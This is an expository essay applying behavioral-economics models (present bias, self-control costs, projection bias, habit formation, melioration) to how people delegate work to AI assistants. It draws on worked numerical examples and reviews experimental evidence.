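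A naive manager with a β of 0.83 would never take the complaints back, while one with a β of 0.89 would do so today. We therefore can't infer from average estimates alone whether people in her position get stuck, because we would also need to know the effort and the weekly loss. Published averages may also be somewhat too low. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) found signs that researchers modestly over-report present bias. Transcription is also only a rough stand-in for reading an AI's proposals, which is less monotonous but takes more judgment.

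### Slow cancellations

Cancelling a contract resembles taking back a decision because both take effort now and bring a benefit later. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. The clubs renewed monthly contracts automatically unless members cancelled in person or in writing. On average, 2.31 full months passed between these members' last visit and their cancellation. At $80 a month, this delay cost them about $185.

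Members could also choose an annual contract, which cost the same as ten monthly fees but expired after a year unless they renewed it. Those who chose the monthly contract paid extra to be able to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year.

Gym members who paid more than $70 a month visited 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 per visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. Naive present bias fits this pattern well, since a naive person overestimates both how often she will exercise and how soon she will cancel. Members predicted 9.50 visits a month, while the actual average was 4.17.

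DellaVigna and Malmendier consider other explanations. People may forget to cancel, but this doesn't explain why they expect to exercise so often. Pressure from sales staff could account for most of the contract choices, but not for the wrong predictions. Members might also overestimate their future efficiency, for example by expecting more free time, which would explain nearly everything that naive present bias does. It is hard to tell which of these last two explanations applies to a manager who expects next week to be quieter.

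Forgetting probably matters more for subscriptions. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied payment records for ten popular services in the United States. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the customer usually has to enter new details to keep a subscription, so doing nothing ends it instead of renewing it. Cancellations jumped in the month of replacement for all ten services.

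Einav and colleagues fitted two models to these data. In the first, subscribers cancel as soon as they notice that a service is no longer worth its price, but on average only 18% of them think about it in an ordinary month. In the second, they always pay attention but find cancelling a burden. Such inertia raised sellers' revenue from the same initial subscribers by 87% in the first model and 120% in the second. In the first model, the increase ranged from 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the stronger force, although they call their evidence for this circumstantial.

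Some people keep a subscription because they don't think about it, not because they're tempted to put off cancelling it. If the manager is inattentive in the same way, a monthly reminder that her assistant still answers the complaints might be enough to get her to take them back. But if she has present bias, she may read the reminder and decide to deal with it next month.

People also partly foresee their inertia. Einav and colleagues describe a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2023) in which a European newspaper offered some readers a subscription that renewed automatically and others one that ended automatically. Fewer people signed up when renewal was automatic. The readers it deterred behaved like a manager who hesitates to hand over a job because she knows she will be slow to take it back. The gym and card data can't show such caution, since they cover only people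 who signed up.

### Two challenges to the theory

Cerrone and Lades (2017) tested the theory directly in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination* and found that naive participants finished earlier than sophisticated ones, the opposite of what they expected. They asked students at Royal Holloway in England to put letters into envelopes on one of three Tuesdays. The job was 20 letters on the first Tuesday, 35 on the second and 60 on the third. Everyone who did it received £8, one week after the last Tuesday. Since delay only meant more work for the same pay, naive participants should have finished no earlier than sophisticated ones.

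Cerrone and Lades estimated each student's β from choices about money, and counted students with a β below 0.95 as present-biased. They classed present-biased students who said they tended to delay things as sophisticated, and those who said they did not as naive. Of the 18 naive students, 72.2% did the job on the first Tuesday, compared with 38.7% of the 31 sophisticated ones.

Cerrone and Lades suggest that habit explains this. Almost all the sophisticated students (97%) said they had recently procrastinated, compared with 56% of the naive ones. People who often procrastinate may learn this about themselves and also find it harder to stop. If so, a manager who knows she puts off taking jobs back might be the least likely to take them back.

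However, the experiment is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. The theory compares people with the same β, but the sophisticated students had a lower average β than the naive ones (0.65 vs. 0.75). The "naive" students were also not very naive, since they expected to finish on date 1.39 on average and actually finished on date 1.44. Some of them may have said they don't delay things because they know they don't.

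The task also gave most students little reason to wait. If effort is proportional to the number of letters, only a student with a β below 20/35, or about 0.57, would prefer to wait from the first Tuesday to the second. The theory then predicts that a naive student with a β of 0.75 does the job straight away, as most students did. The effort of getting to the lecture theatre would raise this threshold, but the experiment didn't measure that effort.

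Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Time*, argue that many choices that look like present bias are mistakes in difficult calculations. They gave people choices between earlier and later payments, and also problems with the same mathematical structure but no delay. In these problems, participants valued a sum of money that shrank by a fixed percentage several times but would be paid immediately. People showed the same patterns in both. They undervalued money after a few rounds of shrinking and then responded too little to further rounds, just as they seem very impatient about short delays and less so about long ones. Those who made larger errors in the problems without delay also made more unusual choices about time.

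The manager could make this kind of mistake too. She can easily picture losing 1.5 units a week, but she may not work out that this comes to 78 over a year. If so, she could leave the complaints with her assistant without being present-biased, and showing her the total might be enough to change her mind.

Complexity is a weaker explanation for the results of the experiments on effort. Participants in *Working over Time* faced much the same choice about how to divide tasks in advance and on the day, so the problem was about equally hard both times. Confusion alone would have given them no clear reason to postpone work when the first date arrived. The critique therefore weakens estimates of β based on money, including those that Cerrone and Lades used, more than it weakens estimates based on work.

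### Putting off delegation

Present bias can also make people delegate too little. Telling an assistant to decide alone may take one click, but many handovers take an afternoon or more. The manager may have to write instructions, give the assistant access to records and check its first attempts. If this takes 10 units of effort and then saves her 1.5 units a week, she faces the same choice as in the take-back example. Starting today feels like a loss of 10 units, and starting next week feels like a loss of 9.2. Every week, a naive manager plans to set up the assistant the following week, and after a year she has missed 78 units of savings.

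Present bias favours whichever option takes less effort now. It leads people to delegate too much when handing over is easier than doing the work, and too little when setting up the handover is harder than carrying on for another week. A manager could put off delegating her scheduling for a year, then put off ending the arrangement for another year.

An AI can also help people with tasks they keep putting off. Suppose an assistant could do most of the work of moving someone's savings to a better account, so that her effort falls from 10 units to 2, while each week of delay still loses her 1.5. She now weighs waiting a week at 0.8 × (2 + 1.5) = 2.8, which is more than the 2 units of effort today, so she acts today even if she is naive. Delegating leaves her better off by her own long-run standards. Einav and colleagues note that several companies already charge a subscription fee to help people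 find and cancel unwanted subscriptions.

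## How an available AI changes choices even when it is not used

The better of the manager's two ways to fix a bad handover hurt her because she kept planning to use it. An option can also hurt someone who never means to take it. For example, doing a tedious job alone may be harder with a chatbot open on the screen. Economists call the loss of well-being from resisting a tempting option a self-control cost.

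Fudenberg and Levine (2026) build a model of AI around this cost in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, a working paper first circulated in May and revised in August. In the model, a junior researcher can learn by doing her own work or let an AI do it.

### The model

In each period, the researcher chooses a short or a long project. If the project succeeds, a short one yields a payoff of 1 immediately, and a long one yields a larger payoff in the next period. G is that later payoff discounted to the present by δ, and it is always more than 1.

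A highly skilled researcher always succeeds. A low-skilled one succeeds with probability p_N when she works alone and with a higher probability, p_A, when the AI does the work. She can become highly skilled by working alone for one period, on either kind of project, but her skill stays low if she uses the AI.

What tempts her is the highest payoff she could expect right now, which Fudenberg and Levine call τ. The value of a period to her is

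payoff now − α × (τ − payoff now)² + discounted later payoff

where α measures how hard she finds it to resist. An AI raises τ from p_N to p_A, because she could now have it do a short project. She bears the higher cost whenever she chooses something that pays less immediately, even if she never opens the AI.

If α is zero, access to an AI can't make her worse off. She will ignore it whenever working alone is better for her in the long run, and will then be as well off as if it did not exist. If α is above zero, ignoring the AI leaves her worse off than if it did not exist.

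### A worked example

Suppose p_N = 0.4, p_A = 0.8, G = 1.5, α = 0.6 and δ = 0.8. Without AI, the short project is worth 0.4, which is also the best immediate payoff. The long project is worth 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.504, so she chooses it.

With AI available, the best immediate payoff is 0.8. If she still works alone, the long project is now worth only 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.216. The short project also falls in value, but only to 0.4 − 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.304, so she now prefers it.

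| Choice with low skill | Value without AI | Value with AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.400 | 0.304 |
| Long project, alone | 0.504 | 0.216 |
| Short project, done by AI | – | 0.800 |
| Long project, done by AI | – | 0.816 |

The AI gives her the best result this period, but it also keeps her unskilled. Once skilled, she gets 1 in every period from short projects. To compare whole careers, Fudenberg and Levine use average present value, which here gives the first period a weight of 0.2 and all later periods together a weight of 0.8:

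- without AI, 0.2 × 0.504 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.901
- with AI available but unused, 0.2 × 0.304 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.861
- with AI used in every period, 0.816.

She therefore does not use the AI, but she is worse off than if it did not exist. She bears the whole loss in the first period, because the AI no longer tempts her once she can do better herself. She would pay a little to have it removed, although she knows she won't use it. A sophisticated person with present bias but no self-control cost would not pay to remove an option she expected to refuse.

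With these numbers, she delegates less than she is tempted to and no more than she would endorse. If G stays at 1.5, she uses the AI when δ is below about 0.736. If she could fix all her choices in advance, and so never had to resist temptation, she would plan to use it only when δ is below about 0.667. She delegates more than she would have chosen beforehand only when δ is between these two values. A less patient researcher, with δ below the lower value, also delegates but would have planned to.

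### Four effects on work and skill

Fudenberg and Levine name four ways the arrival of AI can change what she does. In one, "blowing off", she lets the AI do the long project and gives up the learning. This happens in the example if δ falls to 0.7, because using the AI is then worth more (0.816) than working alone before becoming skilled (0.791).

"Discouragement" means she gives up the long project she would have done without AI and has the AI do a short one instead. If δ is 0.7 and α also rises to 0.7, a short project done by the AI is worth 0.8 to her, compared with 0.752 for a long one.

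The worked example shows "reversal", in which she switches from long to short projects but does both kinds herself. In the basic model this doesn't slow her learning, because both kinds teach equally well. Fudenberg and Levine also analyse a more general version in which long projects can teach more, so the switch could delay her progress.

In the opposite effect, "encouragement", the AI leads her to acquire skill that she would otherwise have avoided. Skill has a drawback in this model because it makes short projects certain to succeed, and therefore more tempting.

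Suppose G and α are both 5 and δ is 0.95, with the same chances of success as before. Without AI, an unskilled researcher gets 0.4 × 5 − 5 × 0.4² = 1.2 per period from long projects. If she became skilled, the effort of resisting short projects would cancel the value of a long one (5 − 5 = 0). She would do short ones instead and get 1, so she prefers to stay unskilled. Once an AI is available, staying unskilled and using it is worth only 0.8 per period, whichever project she gives it. Working alone for one period and then being skilled is worth 0.05 × (−0.4) + 0.95 × 1 = 0.93, so she chooses to learn.

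Her skill rises, but her average present value falls from 1.2 to 0.93. In a study that measured only skill, this would look like a benefit of AI. Fudenberg and Levine's sufficient condition for encouragement requires G to be above 1/p_N + 1/p_A, which is 3.75 here. The self-control problem is also much more severe in this example than in the first. The effect is possible, but the model gives no reason to expect it often.

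### What the results depend on

The reversal occurs because the cost of resisting a temptation grows with the square of its size, so a temptation twice as large has four times the cost. In the first example, the AI lowers the value of the long project by 0.288 but that of the short one by only 0.096. If the cost were α times the gap, the AI would lower both values by 0.24. She would still be worse off, but the AI could not change which of the two projects she prefers to do alone.

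The idea that the effort of self-control rises faster than the temptation predates its application to AI. *Uphill self-control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2010) describes a dieter who can turn down a small dessert when it is the only one offered. When the menu also has a large dessert, having none becomes much harder, and he settles for the small one. In the earlier theory by Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), on which both papers build, the effort is proportional to the temptation, so this cannot happen.

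Levine and Fudenberg (2006), in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, cite experiments in which people found temptations harder to resist when their minds were busy. In a later paper, *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, they say they had used such evidence to argue that the cost of self-control rises faster than the temptation. The evidence makes this assumption plausible, but it doesn't show how steeply the cost of ignoring an AI rises.

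The other results also require that doing the work oneself builds skill, and that the AI is better than an unskilled researcher but worse than a skilled one. If AI outperformed skilled researchers too, they would still be tempted to delegate after training, but they would also have less reason to train.

For working alone to be worthwhile, skill must also last. Fudenberg and Levine give the example of a researcher with no self-control problem who, each period, has a 50% chance of gaining skill if she lacks it and a 50% chance of keeping it if she has it. With the success rates used here, she would succeed on her own at most 70% of the time on average, compared with 80% for the AI, so she should delegate even if she is very patient.

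### Evidence that resisting has a cost

The model contains no estimate of α, and its predictions about AI are untested. However, experiments with other temptations suggest that some people have self-control costs. In *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, Toussaert (2018) had people do a tedious task during which they might be able to read a story. They first ranked versions of the task with and without access to the story, and the version they got then depended partly on a random draw. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have access even though they expected to resist. Virtually all of those who got access anyway resisted.

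This pattern separates self-control costs from present bias. It also suggests that most people would not pay to remove a temptation they expect to resist, at least when the temptation is a story. Raio and Glimcher (2021) measured the cost of self-control across five studies by asking how much people would pay to avoid a temptation. The amounts varied with incentives and stress, so a single value of α probably won't describe even one person well.

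Resisting temptation can also affect later work. In *Temptation at Work* (Bucciol, Houser and Piovesan, 2013), participants who had to resist joining others in watching a funny video for 10 minutes were less productive on a later task. The same researchers found a similar effect in younger children, but not older ones, in *Temptation and productivity* (2011). Unlike a funny video, an AI can do the task that people are trying to do themselves. That may make it more tempting, except when people enjoy the work.

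### A child who can delegate schoolwork

Wei and Zhou (2026), in *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood*, model a present-biased child who chooses how much effort to put into schoolwork and how much of the work to give to an AI. The grade depends on the finished work, regardless of who did it. The child's own effort builds knowledge, judgment and "discipline", the ability to persist with difficult work, which makes later effort easier.

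Unlike Fudenberg and Levine's researcher, the child can use AI and still learn. Wei and Zhou assume a threshold below which delegation adds to knowledge and above which any delegation reduces all three capacities. The threshold depends on the child's own effort and on "governance", their term for supervision and rules at home and school. One such rule lets a child use more AI if she has first done more of the work herself.

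The child goes beyond the threshold if the gain in grades is larger than β times the later losses. The same rule determines when the manager skips reviews. Wei and Zhou assume that β rises with age, so young children discount the harm most. They also assume that the child is sophisticated about her present bias, which is implausible for a six-year-old. The paper describes a version in which adults make more of the decisions for young children, but its main results do not include this.

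The main result splits the long-run harm from delegation into lost discipline and missing knowledge that later lessons build on, as algebra builds on arithmetic. Both make delegation more harmful at younger ages. The two parts count only lost capacities, so the better grades have to be weighed against them.

Wei and Zhou's model assumes rather than derives that AI can do harm. They defend the assumption with experiments in which people remembered more when they produced or recalled material themselves than when they read it. These experiments show that passive study teaches less, but not that it destroys skills a child already has, as delegation above the threshold does in the model.

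The split also occurs when β = 1, so a loss of skill alone would not be evidence of present bias. Present bias affects whether the child would endorse her choice. When β is below 1, but not when it equals 1, she delegates more than she would by her own long-run standards, which is a reason to bind her with rules. Wei and Zhou show that, with β below 1, such rules become more valuable as the later harm grows.

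In this model, an unused AI does the child no harm, but in Fudenberg and Levine's model it can harm the researcher. The two models therefore imply different remedies. If the harm comes from using AI too much, a rule that the child must try first could be enough. If resisting the AI is itself a burden, an AI that is available but that someone has resolved not to use may still do harm, and removing it for a while would help more. Fudenberg and Levine suggest staged access, in which people get AI after they have learned the skill.

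### How to test the two models

A version of Toussaert's experiment could test for self-control costs. Participants would pay a small amount either to have an AI available during a task that builds a skill or to have it removed. A random draw would then give the AI to some of those who had paid to remove it. If they did not use it, as they had expected, present bias could not easily explain why they had paid.

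Reversal predicts that the share of people who do short projects without AI will rise when AI becomes available. This prediction is more unusual because adding an option normally draws people away from the existing ones. A rise would support Fudenberg and Levine, but outside a laboratory, people might also drop long projects because they expect AI to make the results less valuable. An experiment would need to fix the payoffs in advance to exclude that explanation.

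Wei and Zhou propose comparing coursework grades with supervised exams over several years. They predict that the gap will widen where AI replaces children's own work, and that the harm will be greater for children who start younger and in subjects such as mathematics. Existing experiments on learning with AI cover much shorter periods. Even long-term data could not show whether present bias caused the gap, since the same gap could appear without present bias (β = 1). To test for it, researchers would also have to ask students how much of next week's work they want to delegate, and compare the answers with what they choose when the work is due.

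## Predicting one's own preferences after delegating

If students delegate more on the day than they planned a week earlier, the cause may be present bias, or their tastes may have changed in a way they predicted badly. The manager could let her assistant draft her reports for six months, sincerely intending to take the work back, and then find that she no longer wants to write them.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias, because people project today's tastes onto the future. Their simplest version is a weighted average:

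predicted utility = (1 − λ) × true future utility + λ × utility under today's tastes

With λ = 0, a person predicts her future tastes correctly. With λ = 1, she expects them to stay exactly as they are.

Suppose an hour of drafting is worth 10 units to the manager today, because she enjoys it and does it well. A large project is about to take up her time, so she gives the drafting to her assistant for six months. At the end of that period, an hour of drafting will be worth only 4 units to her. She will go back to it only if it is worth at least as much as an hour of other work, which would bring her 6.

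With λ = 0.5, she predicts a value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, and expects to return. After the six months, the true value is 4, so she doesn't return. She makes this mistake whenever λ is above 1/3. Below that, she still overestimates how much she will want to draft, but not by enough to get the decision wrong.

The same bias can then keep her from going back to drafting. Suppose a few weeks of practice would make drafting worth 10 to her again. Because her present taste is 4, she predicts 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. She expects to gain 1 unit an hour over her other work, when she would really gain 4, so the weeks of practice may not seem worthwhile. If λ is above 2/3, she predicts that drafting would be worth less than her other work even after the practice.

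A manager with projection bias and no present bias (β = 1) always does what she thinks is best in the long run, but she predicts her future preferences badly. She has no reason to restrict her later choices, since she doesn't expect to change her mind. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people are unaware of the bias, but they accept that someone could know about it in general and still fall for it each time, as a shopper may know that she buys too much when hungry and still do it.

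### Evidence on mispredicted tastes

Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), who asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some would get it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, and others just after lunch. Each worker also made the choice at one of these two times.

| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
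|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% chose an unhealthy snack | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Hungry workers who expected to be full chose fewer unhealthy snacks than those who expected to be hungry, so they foresaw the direction of the change. But they still chose more than workers who were already full. If 78% of people really want an unhealthy snack when hungry and 26% when full, the hungry workers' choices for a full afternoon were off by about 31% of the gap between those two figures, and the full workers' choices for a hungry afternoon by about 42%. These percentages compare shares of people rather than units of well-being, so they give only a rough idea of λ.

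In a study similar to the one in Crawford's lecture, heroin addicts asked just before their regular dose of a maintenance drug valued an extra dose almost twice as highly as those asked just after it. Both groups would have received the extra dose five days later, so present bias can't easily explain the difference.

In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied mail orders for cold-weather items. They estimate that customers are 3.95% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. People who order a coat on a freezing day apparently overestimate how much they will want it later.

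*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions. According to *Weather matters when buying a home or car* (2012), a news report on the research, sales of black vehicles fall by 2.1% when the temperature is 20 degrees higher, and by 5.6% when the sky is clear instead of overcast. A sunny day might just draw a buyer's attention to how hot a black car gets, without changing how she expects to feel about it later.

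These effects are fairly small, and they concern hunger, craving and weather, which people have a lot of experience with. Nobody has had much practice predicting how they will feel about their own work after delegating it for half a year, so the errors could be larger there, but we can't infer that from the weather studies.

### Handovers that are hard to undo

A bias that depends on a person's mood that day could make people delegate too little as often as too much. Loewenstein and colleagues show that the two errors are no longer equally likely when people have many chances to buy something and can't easily undo the purchase.

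Suppose the manager can sign up for a year of automated drafting on any Monday. In an average week the relief is worth 4 units to her and the arrangement costs her 5, so she shouldn't sign. In a dreadful week the relief is worth 8. If she decides that week, with λ = 0.5, she expects the relief to average 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 a week over the year, so she signs. In a quiet week the relief is worth only 2, so she expects an average of 3 and rightly declines. But she can decide again every Monday, so she will sign up in the first dreadful week.

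Now suppose the average relief is 6 units, so that she should sign. She may refuse in a quiet week because she expects only 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 units of relief, but she will probably correct the mistake by signing within a few weeks. A mistaken handover lasts longer, but only because cancelling is harder than signing.

Projection bias can also cause too little delegation. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that people tend not to buy things they would come to like only after owning them for a while, and suggest free trials for such cases. A manager who dislikes the idea of an assistant today may likewise underestimate how much she would value it after a month.

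### Forward-looking and overlooked habits

Drafting may lose its appeal because the manager gets used to not doing it. Economists speak of habit formation when present use of something raises the later desire for it. In the version that Loewenstein and colleagues analyse, a person's satisfaction depends on the difference between what she consumes now, c, and what she is used to, s. Her habit, s, moves part of the way towards her latest consumption in each period:

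new s = (1 − γ) × old s + γ × previous c

Suppose the manager hands over four jobs every month and γ = 0.5. The level she is used to rises from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5, so the four jobs exceed it by 4 in the first month, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and 0.5 in the fourth. To keep feeling as relieved as she did at the start, she would have to hand over six jobs in the second month and eight in the third. If she stopped delegating in the fourth month, she would be 3.5 below what she was used to, although she had managed well without an assistant before.

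Becker and Murphy's (1988) economic theory of addiction assumes that people foresee how a habit will change their preferences. A forward-looking addict takes up a habit only if its benefits over her whole life outweigh the weaker satisfaction and stronger desire that come later. She may end up consuming a lot and still agree with her earlier plan. She has no projection bias (λ = 0 in the formula).

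A person who completely overlooks the habit has λ = 1. In the first month, she expects the same four jobs to bring her as much relief in every later month. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people with projection bias consume too much early. Under plausible assumptions, they also keep raising their consumption above their latest plan as the habit grows. The proof concerns someone who divides a fixed income over three periods, so it applies to delegation only by analogy.

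Smokers seem to be somewhere in between. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day thought they might still be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Among students who smoked more than a pack a day, 68% expected to be smoking five years later, and 80% still smoked at least half a pack a day. Those heavy smokers already had the habit, so some of the error probably came from overconfidence about quitting.

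Field experiments have given mixed results. In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) paid some students and staff at Berkeley $100 to go to the gym eight times in a month. They reported that this group later made 0.188 more visits a week than a control group and had not predicted the increase. But *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* found errors in those estimates. The corrected estimates don't confirm that a habit formed, so participants were right not to predict one.

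Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Rational Habit Formation* that some people did look ahead. They gave households in India soap dispensers with sensors and told some of them that monitoring would start later. These households washed their hands more even before monitoring began, as Becker and Murphy's theory predicts if people know that practice now will make washing easier later. The announcement may have prompted them to think about the future, though, and people who start using an AI assistant rarely get such an announcement.

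### Giving up sooner after using AI

If delegating to an AI makes people's own work less attractive to them, they should be less willing to do that work once the AI is gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that tested this with 1,222 participants recruited online.

In the first experiment, all participants worked on 15 fraction problems. One group could use an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the result. They removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither wrong answers nor skipping reduced their pay.

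The second experiment added a short test at the start, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows the results for the final three problems, which both groups did without AI.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
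| 3, reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group with weak arithmetic could meet this requirement by asking the AI. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on the test at the start. The difference in solved problems shrank to 6 percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24).

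The effect also seems to depend on how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mostly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done similarly well on the initial test, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the beginning.

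Liu and colleagues propose two explanations for the skipping. The first is that when an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to take less time, so the same problem feels harder than before. This resembles the habit model, where satisfaction depends on what a person is used to. The effect would also reinforce itself, because each handover would make unaided work feel more effortful and the next handover more attractive. The second explanation is that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they can do, so they give up early.

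The experiments didn't test whether using the AI made later problems feel harder, or whether people foresaw this. People who had used the AI had also practised less, so the last problems may have been harder for them. Some may have been annoyed that the assistant was gone. To test for a shift in felt effort, researchers could ask people to rate how hard the same problem was, then compare AI users with non-users who were equally good at it. They would also have to ask participants in advance how they expected to feel, since an effect that people foresee isn't projection bias.

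Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment at the individual level. But each session lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems followed immediately, so we don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with months of use.

### Developers who don't want to work without AI

Experienced programmers have used AI for much longer, and some now refuse to do certain tasks without it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found this when it tried to repeat an earlier study of whether AI makes programmers faster. The 57 developers in the new study submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't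 allowed.

One participant compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. This sounds like the shift in felt effort that Liu and colleagues propose. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, but the time difference is enough to explain that choice without habit.

METR thinks the main reason for the refusals is that developers now expect AI to speed them up more. Lower pay probably contributed, since the new study paid $50 an hour instead of $150. It is unclear whether the developers' expectations are right. In METR's study from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new data, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers this estimate unreliable because developers held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.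 If some developers overestimate the speed-up, accurate feedback could correct that mistaken belief, whereas a habit might survive it.

### Learning or habit

The example has so far treated the drop in the manager's valuation from 10 to 4 as a loss, but it may reflect something she learned. Before the handover, she had always written her reports herself. Six months later, she has tried both arrangements, and she may have found that the assistant's drafts are good and that she never liked drafting as much as she thought. Her later preference would then be better informed than her earlier plan to go back.

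Experience often teaches people things they couldn't have imagined. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people who were not on dialysis guessed that life with it would score 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while patients gave it 0.56. Few would say the patients should defer to that guess. But the patients have also adapted to their condition, so even here it is hard to separate what they have learned from how their tastes have changed. Whether acting on a changed judgment can ever count as weakness of will is partly a philosophical question.

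*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in preferences that could reflect either learning or habit. In the study, 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. Shi and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to people learning that the AI is more supportive than they expected. The small change in the non-personal group fits this explanation, since a general habit of chatting with an AI should have affected that group too. But a habit of confiding in the AI would produce the same results, and the study measured what people said they preferred, not whom they turned to.

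Asking people before they delegate to predict their later preferences would show whether a change in those preferences surprised them, but not why. They could be surprised because they underestimated the AI or because they overlooked the effect of habit.

A month without the assistant would better distinguish habit from learning, because the manager should remember what she learned about the quality of its drafts, while her habit should weaken. In the example with γ = 0.5, the level she is used to would halve every month. If doing the drafting herself became more attractive again during the break, habit would be the likelier explanation. Researchers would also have to measure her writing skill, because regaining it could by itself make drafting more attractive.

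Researchers could also have a second group of managers read an AI assistant's drafts and error record for six months while still writing their own reports. If these managers lost as much interest in drafting as those who had delegated it, learning about the AI would be enough to explain the change. If only the managers who had delegated lost interest, they would probably have become less skilled or got used to not doing the work.

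## Small handovers that add up to a large one

A manager who hands all her drafting to an AI assistant for six months makes one large decision, which she can think about beforehand. Delegation can also grow in small steps. She might let the assistant answer one routine email, then a less routine one, until a year later it makes most of her decisions, although she never decided that it should. Even without present bias, she may have a good reason for each step and still end up worse off than when she started.

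### Choosing what pays more at the moment

In *Melioration* (1991), Herrnstein and Prelec studied choices that people spread over time, such as how often to exercise or how much to work. They define melioration as always choosing the option that is most rewarding at the moment, ignoring how the choice changes the later rewards of all the options. They argue that it leads to results that are predictably bad by people's own preferences, and note that people often complain about such choices, saying for instance that they work too hard or waste time.

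Suppose p is the share of recent decisions that the manager has delegated. The more she delegates, the less she knows about her department, so she makes worse decisions herself and gives the assistant worse instructions. A decision she makes herself is worth 6 − 5p² units, and one she delegates is worth 8 − 5p².

| Share delegated (p) | Own decision | Delegated decision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
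| 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 3.55 | 5.55 | 4.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Whatever she has done so far, delegating the next decision is worth 2 more than making it herself. If she always takes the option worth more, she ends up delegating everything, and her decisions are worth 3 on average, half as much as before she had an assistant. If p is the share of decisions she delegates, the average is 6 + 2p − 5p², which is highest at p = 0.2. Delegating more than that lowers the average. Going from 50% to 51%, for example, gains her 0.02 per decision from the extra delegation but lowers the value of every decision by about 0.05.

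Addiction researchers call this gradual decline the primrose path. At the end of it, the manager still sees no reason to take decisions back, because a decision she makes herself is now worth only 1. But suppose p is measured over her last ten decisions. If she takes one decision back, she loses 2 units immediately, but p falls to 0.9 for the next ten decisions. Each of these is worth 0.95 more, a total gain of 9.5.

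Now suppose p covers her last 100 decisions. Taking one decision back still gains her about 10 units in total, but each later decision improves by only 0.1, so the benefit is much harder to notice.

Melioration can also make people delegate too little. Herrnstein and Prelec's theory predicts that people underinvest in activities that become more rewarding the more they do them. For example, a manager may get better at instructing her AI assistant as she delegates more, so that each delegated decision is worth 5 + 3p, where p is the share of decisions she delegates. If each decision she makes herself is always worth 6, she will never start delegating, although delegating everything would bring her 8 per decision.

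### When people meliorate in experiments

Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, tested whether people make this mistake when they earn real money. Participants repeatedly chose between two keys, each of which released a coin. In a version that closely resembles the manager's problem, every coin was worth a cent, and coins from one key always took two seconds less to fall. But the more often someone had used that faster key in the last ten choices, the longer coins from both keys took to fall. To earn the most in the time available, people had to avoid the faster key almost entirely, but the 24 participants chose it almost 80% of the time.

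Another 20 people did the same task, except that their choices affected how much the coins were worth instead of how fast they fell. The screen showed each coin's value, and people chose the tempting key only about 30% of the time. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that amounts are easier to compare because they come as numbers, while people have to estimate a delay.

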